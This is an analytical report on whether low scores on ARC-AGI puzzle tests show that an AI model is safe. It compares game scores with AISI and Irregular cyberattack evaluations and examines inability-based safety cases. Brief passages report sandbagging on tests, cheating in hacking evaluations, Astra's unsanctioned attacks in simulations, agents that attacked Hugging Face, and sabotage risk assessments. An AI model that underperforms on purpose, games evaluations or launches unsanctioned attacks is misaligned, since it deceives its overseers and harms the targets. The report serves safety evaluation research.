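1. Write a scale for each of 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Level 0 means that a question makes no such demand, and level 5 or above means that it makes an extreme one.
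2. Have a language model rate every question on every scale. Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.
3. Give the questions to the model under study and find the level on each scale at which it succeeds about half the time. This level is the model's ability on that scale.
4. Train a simple program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether the model will answer it correctly.

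The program predicted with about 88% accuracy whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would answer unseen questions correctly. It beat rival methods by the widest margin on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it, which are the cases that matter for generalising from a failure. But its accuracy has to be compared with the model's own success rate, because if a model answers 75% of the questions correctly, always predicting success will be right 75% of the time.

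The ratings can also show that a benchmark is mislabelled. One set of civil service exam questions, labelled a test of logical reasoning, also required a good deal of specialised knowledge. A model that failed it might reason well but lack that knowledge.

Rating the demands of each question gives a better idea of how far a failure generalizes than a general factor does. A failure on a question that demands level 4 reasoning and almost nothing else predicts failure on other questions with a similar demand, but it predicts very little about questions that demand mostly knowledge. But Zhou and colleagues rated text questions that a model answers in one go, so their scales do not cover exploring a game over hundreds of moves. A language model also produced the ratings, and it may misjudge what makes a question hard for other systems.

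### The score history of the ARC tests

A diagnosis of one model in one harness does not expire. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% in March 2026, and nothing that a later model does will change that. The claim that expires is the broader one, that AI cannot yet do this kind of thing. On the ARC tests, such claims have been expiring faster:

| Test | Date | Score | System | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | 87.5% | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | Model alone, very large computing budget |
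| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | 97.5% | Opus 5 | Model alone |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Model alone |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | 37.6% | Opus 4.5 | Model alone |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | 54% | Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq's refinement software |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 90.4% | Opus 5 | Model alone |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | 91.25% | Fields Model | Built for the competition, offline |
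| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's official harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's official harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Opus 5 | ARC Prize's official harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra | Standard |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard |
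| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter |

The March 2026 score uses the baseline that ARC Prize adopted in April. The December 2026 scores for ARC-AGI-3 come from Faisal.

A test is saturated when the best systems all score so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. If 90% counts as saturation, ARC-AGI-1 took more than six years to saturate after its publication in November 2019. ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize launched on 24 March 2025, took 16 months at most. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 only matched earlier top scores on both tests, so other models had reached those scores sooner.

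ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on 3 September, but only in the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a system keep its reasoning between moves. In the Standard harness, which does not, the best score was still 81.2% on 4 December. The test was therefore solved in about five months in one harness and was still unsolved after more than eight in the other.

By July, models using a harness written for the games had nearly perfect scores on the public ones. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened on the screen, and use it to plan their moves. They reported 98.98% with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9% on the same games in the official harness. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below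 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result, which raises the total, and ARC Prize has not verified it. Even after a generous discount, the gain over the official harness would be very large.

The scoring rule makes the ARC-AGI-3 curve look steeper than the underlying improvement. Because RHAE squares the ratio of moves, a system that halves its moves on the levels it already completes can quadruple its score. Opus 5's 30.2% is 3.9 times Sol's 7.8%, about the increase that halving moves alone could produce. But shorter play was probably not the main cause, since The Decoder reports that Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them with at least human efficiency.

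Three tests are too few to establish a trend, and the conditions differed from one to the next. Developers also had more reason to work on the later tests. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all publishing ARC scores with their new models, according to ARC Prize. ARC-AGI-1 lasted so long partly because few people were trying to beat it when it appeared.

The forecasts that accompanied the scores did not last long either. In December 2025 ARC Prize expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas, but nine months later Astra had a nearly perfect score in one harness. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough about how they trained these models for anyone to tell whether they used new ideas or applied existing methods to a new kind of problem.

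### Training on a test's format

ARC Prize is right that its individual hidden games "can't be memorized", but a developer can still train a model on their format. The Decoder sketches how this might work for interactive puzzles. Annotators would label reasoning, useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries in games similar to the published ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, would then strengthen exploring, planning, discovering rules and correcting mistakes. Anthropic has not explained how Opus 5 improved, and there is no proof that it did any of this.

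ARC Prize calls the general problem "overfitting on knowledge". In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, so a hidden test set reveals the problem. A hidden test set can't do this when its puzzles resemble the public ones and a reasoning model's training has covered that kind of puzzle thoroughly. ARC Prize suspects this happened with the first two versions of its test, but it cannot tell whether developers did it on purpose and is "not precisely sure" how much it raised scores.

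The ability a model gains by training on a test's format is real. A student who practises hundreds of logic puzzles gets better at them, and some of that skill may help with other problems. But the improvement changes how we should interpret the earlier failure. If the model failed for lack of practice, developers could close the gap in months without any advance in general learning.

The best available check compares gains on ARC-AGI-3 with gains on a test that developers had less reason to prepare for, such as Guanghan Ning's private set of Witness puzzles. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on the Witness puzzles, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored well above Anthropic's Fable models, which reached around 20%. If that gain had come entirely from a better general ability to learn games, Opus 5 should have scored higher than Fable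 5 on the Witness puzzles too.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize disputes this reading. Ning singled out two puzzles, one familiar and one unusual. Kamradt replied that the familiar one may not have tested novelty at all, and that Opus 5's poor result on the unusual one could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring much lower overall. He is right that two puzzles prove little, but his reply does not explain why the overall gain on Witness was so much smaller.

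Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. He expects interactive reasoning to develop as AI programming did. Models first saturated HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises, then moved on to regularly updated competitions, and now work as coding agents on real software. On this view, developers first train on the most prominent test, and the narrow skill gradually broadens as researchers add unusual cases.

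The results of the December 2026 competition fit either account. Faisal reports that the same two teams, Fields Model and Tufa Labs, took the top two places on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. According to Fields Model's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), its ARC-AGI-3 result was 1.40 points behind the winner's. Success on both formats suggests methods that work on more than one kind of puzzle, but the teams knew both formats in advance and could have built a separate system for each. Faisal also mentions a model trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, although it had only 76 million parameters and therefore little general ability to draw on.

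The evidence suggests that models became better at learning unfamiliar games in 2026, but that ARC-AGI-3 scores exaggerate the improvement. How much they exaggerate it is uncertain, because the Witness comparison is the only one of its kind here, covers one generation of models and depends on one researcher's puzzles. Testers could estimate the exaggeration by giving Astra and Fable 5.2 games that require the same exploration and goal-finding but have no grid, no fixed set of keys and no published examples.

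### What ARC-AGI-4 will test

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and, according to Faisal, aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. The test targets what ARC Prize calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. All the earlier tests required the solver to find a rule or goal that the designers had already devised.

A year earlier, ARC Prize had written that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well within the realm of science fiction". But Faisal reports that it now credits leading AI systems with being able to work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Its examples include OpenAI's reported proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. ARC Prize thinks this work draws on the goal-finding,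 planning, memory and exploration that ARC-AGI-3 tests. ARC-AGI-4 would test the earlier step of having the idea that makes a problem worth stating.

Invention is harder to score than puzzle-solving, because a new idea has no answer key. If ARC Prize writes an answer key in advance, the solver is still looking for an idea that someone else has already had. If it uses judges, scores will depend on the judges' taste, as scores on the Remote Labor Index do.

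The human baseline will be a problem too. ARC Prize quotes Chollet's rule that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. Ordinary people can explore an unfamiliar game and often finish it within minutes, but few have an original idea on request. Unless ARC Prize finds a kind of invention that most people manage easily, a model could fail ARC-AGI-4 for the same reason that most people would.

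## Whether systems that fail these tests are less dangerous

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can justify a weaker safeguard only if systems that score low are also less able to cause harm. In 2026, testers measured how well several leading models could carry out cyberattacks, and ARC Prize scored most of the same models on its games. Comparing the results gives a rough check on whether the low scorers are less dangerous.

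### Game scores next to attack results

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI systems, built a simulated company network of about 20 computers called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In each run, AISI gives the model initial access to the network, directs it to attack, and lets it use up to 100 million tokens.

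Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished 3 of its 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 later finished 3 of 10 runs as well, and that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10.

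The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its largest suite, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws in these products, so the model may have to find one that nobody knew about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 challenges and Astra solved 86.

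Developers also classify their own models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of stricter protections against misuse and theft. OpenAI uses two thresholds in each area of risk, High and the more severe Critical.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score at the time | Result on a cyberattack test | Developer's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (official harness) | AISI: 16 of 32 steps on average | Anthropic: AI Safety Level 3 |
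| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% (official harness) | AISI: finished 3 of 10 runs | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview | — | AISI: finished 3 of 10 runs, then 6 of 10 with a newer version | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (official harness) | Irregular: 34 of 226 challenges | OpenAI: High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (Standard), 99.9% (Provider Adapter) | Irregular: 86 of 226 challenges | OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity |

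The dashes mark cells without a confirmed figure. Mythos Preview was the best model of its time at cyberattacks, but without an ARC-AGI-3 score it can't support or weaken the argument from failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety document, gives an indirect clue about GPT-5.5. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant, a related but different model, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

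### The two models near zero

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both scored at most 0.5% on the games, yet Opus 4.6 got halfway through a 20-hour attack and GPT-5.5 sometimes completed it. GPT-5.5 did even better on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. Of the six that would take an expert at least eight hours, it solved five every time within a tight token limit and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

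These results make GPT-5.5 a counterexample to the claim that a system scoring near zero on ARC-AGI-3 can do no serious damage, whether or not its score was accurate. The score may have been so low partly because ARC Prize's software deleted the model's reasoning between moves. In that case, anyone who relied on the score would have underestimated the model. If the score was accurate, GPT-5.5 was bad at learning unfamiliar games but could still take over a simulated network.

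The extent of the possible damage is less certain. The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once given access. GPT-5.5 matched that version of Mythos Preview on finished runs, so the same conclusion probably applies to it. Many real organisations have weak defences, and AISI urged them to install security updates and control access more carefully.

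Astra's results have a similar limit. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, given the right tools and access. Irregular found that Astra discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, but solved none of the challenges in the hardest category and did not break into any fully hardened target. The two accounts are compatible because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened.

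### Limits of the comparison

The table does not show that game scores and hacking ability are unrelated, because only four models have both results and all four come from two companies. The first two took AISI's test and the last two took Irregular's, so these figures don't show how much better Sol is at hacking than GPT-5.5.

The set-ups differ as well. ARC Prize gave the models no tools and stopped them after five times the number of moves humans used. AISI's models could act on a network and had a very large budget. A model might do badly in one test and well in the other because one set-up suited it better. To rule this out, testers would have to run both tests with the same software and budget.

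Small numbers of runs add uncertainty. A model that finishes 3 of 10 runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 finished runs to 6 could easily be due to chance, although the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

That second simulation, Cooling Tower, imitates a computer system that controls industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. A misleading failure here is more worrying than one in a game because people may rely on it directly.

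AISI had the same difficulty with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going.

A success may also be less impressive than it looks. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that reaches the goal in a way the testers did not intend may lack the skill they meant to measure, although in a hacking test, finding an unintended way in is close to the skill being tested.

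How dangerous a system seems also depends on which general-intelligence test is used. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on the newer ARC-AGI-3, so someone judging its danger would have been alarmed by the first score and reassured by the second. OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity based on other tests.

Models scored so low on ARC-AGI-3 at launch that the test was almost useless for comparing them, and it was a poor guide to danger for the same reason. According to AISI, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. There is no reason to think those models would have beaten the leading models of March 2026 at ARC-AGI-3's games. If harmless and dangerous models both score about zero, the score can't show which ones are dangerous.

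### Whether general and hazardous abilities rise together

No published study appears to correlate ARC-AGI-3 scores with results on dangerous-capability evaluations. The nearest work is *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024). It used principal component analysis on standard benchmarks to compute a general capability score for many language models, then measured how closely this score correlated with their results on benchmarks that researchers described as measures of safety.

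"Safetywashing" found that many safety benchmarks track general capability closely, so a developer could report ordinary progress as progress on safety. On one benchmark, more capable models tended to score as less safe, because it tests for knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons and they knew more of it.

This finding seems to conflict with the results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but the two studies measured different kinds of "general" ability. Ren and colleagues built their capability score from tests that depend heavily on knowledge, such as exams and mathematics problems, whereas ARC Prize tries to remove knowledge from its test. A broad average of academic and coding benchmarks may therefore be a fair guide to which models are likely to be hazardous, while a single puzzle test is a poor one.

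The 2024 result is now mostly of historical interest. The models were much weaker than today's, and multiple-choice questions about weapons measure what a model knows, not what it can do. The spread in the models' ages may also have inflated the correlation, as in Epoch AI's comparisons.

AISI has found a similar parallel between hacking and programming. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over a similar period. AISI describes software engineering as related to hacking but broader. Models might well improve at both together because both draw on knowledge of code, so the similar trends don't prove that one skill depends on the other.

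Irregular's comparison of Sol and Astra comes closest to a fair test of whether hacking ability improves along with game playing, because both models came from one company and faced the same version of the challenges. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the games in ARC Prize's shared harness and solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges. In multi-stage attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

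The gains were uneven, however. In a group of smaller tasks, Sol already succeeded at 94% of simulated network attacks, so Astra could improve only slightly. Whatever made Astra so much better at unfamiliar games did not make it noticeably better at avoiding detection, where it scored 52% and Sol 51%. Comparing the two models can't show why the other skills improved, since OpenAI probably changed many things between them.

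### Why the games miss what an attacker uses

Hacking is easier with the kind of stored knowledge that ARC Prize tried to keep out of its games. Software on company networks has manuals, published code, error messages and a long public record of earlier flaws. AISI's tasks include working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites and breaking encryption, all of which people have written about extensively.

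ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives an economic reason to expect this pattern to last. Companies have to pay for the data and automatic checkers that make a model good at a new kind of work, so they start where the return is highest, and programming was an early choice. A model that gets better at finding and fixing faults in code also gets better at finding faults to exploit, so some hacking ability comes with the coding products companies already want to build. Before ARC-AGI-3 became a prominent benchmark, companies had much less reason to train models on wordless grid games.

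The tests also differ in who supplies the goal. In ARC-AGI-3 the model has to discover it, but AISI told its models to attack the network, and Irregular gave each challenge a definite objective. A criminal would also give the model a goal, so it would matter little if the model were bad at choosing its own.

ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted moves heavily, but in AISI's attack simulation a model can try many things that don't work and still take over the network. An attacker can also start again after a failed run. If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 83%. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full-length run with Opus 4.6, so repeated attempts would not be expensive.

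This difference might shrink on a network with good defences. ARC Prize argues that a system that needs fewer moves also faces fewer hazards. On a monitored network, every failed attempt could alert a defender, so a system that learned the layout quickly would have an advantage over one that relied on trial and error. AISI plans to build simulations with active monitoring and real-time incident response. If models with low game scores fail those simulations while models with high scores succeed, ARC-AGI-3 scores would give testers useful evidence about attacks on well-defended systems.

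In its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize argued more broadly that agents at work will face unfamiliar websites, internal tools and procedures, and will often fail there in the same ways as in the games. On this view, a model that fails the games should also get lost in a network it has never seen.

Opus 4.6 found its way through about the first 16 steps of The Last Ones. The network was new to it but was built from familiar kinds of software, so the model could use what it already knew. ARC Prize's games contain much less that is familiar. Its argument may hold for workplaces whose tools and rules are entirely unfamiliar, but most company networks are not like that. ARC Prize later wrote that its games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

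### Dangerous systems without general ability

Some AI systems pose risks even though nobody would call them generally intelligent. The clearest examples are in biology, where researchers use protein models to predict how a protein will behave or to design a new one. A protein model learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins. It cannot read an instruction or press a key, so it could not take ARC-AGI-3, but it might help someone design harmful proteins.

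AISI has tested safeguards against this risk. In October 2026 it published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found the filtering "effective and selective", but said it might not withstand further training intended to restore the missing ability.

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for life-science research, starting from GPT-5.5, and rated it High, but below Critical, in biology and chemistry. Outside biology, its abilities are comparable to GPT-5.5's, so it would probably have failed ARC-AGI-3 about as badly in the same harness. Its biology training gave OpenAI something extra to assess that grid games like those in ARC-AGI-3 would not have revealed.

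General and narrow systems can also work together. A second AISI study from October tested whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, to learn whether developers can reduce risk by allowing only approved people to use such tools. If an agent can rebuild a tool from a description, restricting access to the original protects less. The agent could then add to biological risk mainly by writing code, regardless of its score on unfamiliar games.

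A system can also do well on these tests without posing any obvious danger. The Tiny Recursive Model did well on ARC-AGI-1 for its size, but it does nothing except solve puzzles.

### Help from AI in a biology laboratory

Failing a general-intelligence test doesn't make a model safe, and doing well on tests of dangerous knowledge doesn't prove that it makes people more dangerous. The best evidence for the second point is a randomised trial of 153 novices that Hong and colleagues describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The participants attempted laboratory procedures used in work with viruses. One group could use leading language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

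The main question was whether participants completed the core of the whole process. Of those with AI, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The models had done well on written biology tests, so those tests overstated how much practical help a beginner would get. Nearly all participants failed despite having general intelligence, good tools and plenty of information, which suggests that lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

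The trial was too small to show that the models gave no help. Only four or five of the roughly 76 people in each group completed the process, and with so few successes, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate more often than it would detect one. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range of plausible values ran from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

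The result also applies only to the models and people in the trial. The participants used the models in the summer of 2025, before any of the systems in the table existed. A later model might explain laboratory work better, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from the same help than a beginner. Citing the trial as proof that AI can't contribute to biological harm is another argument from failure, this time the failure of people using a model.

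### Access and behaviour

Two models with equal scores on every test of ability can pose very different risks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. Anthropic can monitor how people use Opus 4.6 and ban those who misuse it. GLM-5.2's developer can't do this once people download the model and run it on their own computers, and those users can often train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

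A model may also do harm without anyone asking it to. When ARC Prize tested Astra with a code-running harness, testers saw no sign of it trying to break out of the isolated environment where it ran its programs. In September 2026, however, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Astra had opportunities in the simulations that it did not have in ARC Prize's games, so its good conduct in the games was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

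In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's best official score on ARC-AGI-3 at the time was 7.8%, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, though that score may not describe every model involved. The low score did not show that the agents were safe, since the attack happened about two months before any OpenAI model came close to mastering the test's games.

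## How safety frameworks use failed tests

A low score on grid games is poor evidence that a model is harmless, but AI companies have long used failures on other tests to justify releasing their models. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 policy for deciding what safeguards its models need, OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Its evaluations had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or hacking.

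An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe enough because tests show it cannot do a particular harmful task. Developers can present it in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm where they plan to use it. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

### The steps of an inability argument

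Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare the developer's task to showing that a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument claims that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. A control argument claims that the robber is in jail, and a trustworthiness argument that he doesn't steal. The inability argument has to hold with every restriction removed, even if the developer lets anyone download the model. It has these steps:

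1. **Harm.** The developer names an outcome it will not accept, such as terrorists using the model to make a biological weapon.
2. **Required tasks.** A red team, a group that thinks like an attacker, lists the ways in which users or the model itself could bring that outcome about.
3. **Proxy tests.** Nobody can safely test whether a model can build a weapon, so the red team designs harmless tasks, such as answering questions about weapon development. It chooses them so that a model that can't do them can't carry out the harmful plan either.
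4. **Failure.** The model fails the proxy tests, even after the developer has trained it on examples of people completing them.
5. **Margin.** The model fails by so much that better software, further training or experience gained in use will not make it dangerous while it is in service.
6. **Conclusion.** The model cannot cause the harm, so it does not need safeguards against it.

Different errors break the argument at different steps:

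| Error | Step it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The red team overlooks a way of causing the harm | Required tasks | A new kind of cyberattack |
| The test demands something an attacker doesn't need | Proxy tests | The model has to guess a goal that an attacker would give it |
| The set-up hides the ability | Failure | The harness deletes the model's earlier reasoning |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Failure | The model recognises that it is in a test |
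| Testers make too few attempts | Failure | Ten failures in a row, which a model with a 26% success rate could still produce |
| Someone improves the system after release | Margin | A user builds a better harness |

Only errors at the failure step are strictly false failures, because the model has the ability that the test measures. When the test is a badly chosen proxy, the model may lack the tested ability and still be dangerous. A general-intelligence test is a bad proxy for hacking ability. GPT-5.5 scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3 but could still take over a simulated company network.

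*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through the steps for cyberattacks. In one scenario, the system helps someone with technical knowledge but no hacking expertise find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tests are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a secret string hidden in a target system. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. The argument holds if the system cannot raise non-experts to the apprentice's level.

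The pass mark therefore depends on which attacker the developer is worried about. It is hard to measure because study volunteers may be less motivated than a real attacker. Goemans and colleagues warn that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data on this.

They also recommend testing at least the simplest ways of causing harm, because a system that can't manage those is unlikely to enable anything worse. This saves effort, but it assumes that tasks get harder for machines in the same order as for people. The Remote Labor Index gives reason to doubt this, since models did not fail more often on freelance projects that took professionals longer. A model might fail a beginner's exercise and still complete an attack that an expert would find laborious. Testing tasks across a range of difficulties would be safer than testing only the easiest.

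Goemans and colleagues list other known weaknesses, which they call defeaters. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks the system does badly. A state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws and get better performance from it than the testers did. For entirely new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline, which would not work for a model people have already downloaded.

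In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that leading models were very unlikely to be capable of underperforming on purpose. Anthropic was less confident in 2026, when its policy described AI as a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Training a model on demonstrations of the task should expose most hidden abilities. But Clymer and colleagues point out that this can miss an ability if the model would succeed by a different method from the one demonstrated, or if there are too few demonstrations.

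Small doubts add up because the argument depends on every step. If a developer were 95% sure of each of the five steps before the conclusion, and the steps could fail independently, it could be only 77% sure of the whole argument. At 90% for each step, that falls to 59%. If a step is wrong, the failed tests no longer give a good reason to expect safety, though a catastrophe would not necessarily follow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) briefly sketches an inability argument and warns that such a case might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

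Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as highly practical and able to give strong confidence, but say they apply poorly to more powerful systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. The researchers expect developers to rely first on inability arguments and then, as models improve, on control arguments.

### Anthropic: from a margin to a judgement

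Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, the company could release a model with its ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply the stricter protections of AI Safety Level 3. The company had to show that the model was far enough from the thresholds, so doubt about this also required Level 3.

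Claude Opus 4, released that same month, was the first model to trigger them. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 could give people with basic technical training significant help in making biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model could. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as people who had only the internet. Anthropic added filters that block dangerous answers and tightened security around the model's weights.

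Showing that a model falls short of a threshold by a safe margin is harder than showing that it falls short at all. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, posted on its updates page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety buffer. The buffer was supposed to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power, which counts both extra hardware and better algorithms. Anthropic said its techniques could not confidently predict how much a model would improve over that range.

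Some of Anthropic's tests lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these methods, a model is more likely to fail a task it can do. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models' abilities to be low.

A fixed buffer also runs out sooner when progress speeds up. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which a year of normal progress equals a ninefold increase in effective computing power. At that pace, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. If progress doubled in the policy's sense, to 81-fold a year, the buffer would last about five months, less than the six-month gap between evaluations that Anthropic allowed from late 2024.

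By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed another threshold, the ability to automate AI research. It determined that Opus 4.6 had not, but said that reaching such a conclusion required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, which calls for developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. It does not fix in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company thinks it can't yet specify them in detail. For sabotage, Anthropic expects the argument to rest heavily on the models' limited abilities at first, and later to require monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the models behave.

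Anthropic's own experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its assessment is adequate. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer when the report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves important information out of its public version.

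In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi identifies flexibility as the basic design principle of the new version. Flexibility lets Anthropic respond to dangers that a fixed list of tests would miss. But a company that chooses its tests after seeing how the model performs can also more easily emphasise the ones the model fails, and Goemans and colleagues warned of commercial pressure to do this.

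#### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card and the doubling threshold

Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as met if it observes or expects progress in AI's overall abilities to run at twice the normal rate, and if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. The threshold can also be met if models could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model. That minimum is below the doubling that the policy requires, but an inability argument needs an upper limit, and this estimate doesn't rule out a doubling.

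On 5 November METR published its own 11-week investigation, which drew on confidential data from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The interval includes 2, so the rate of progress may or may not have doubled.

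In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can check this only in part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

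On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it believed the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, the company told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. The model's failure to meet the threshold therefore did not settle whether the company had met it.

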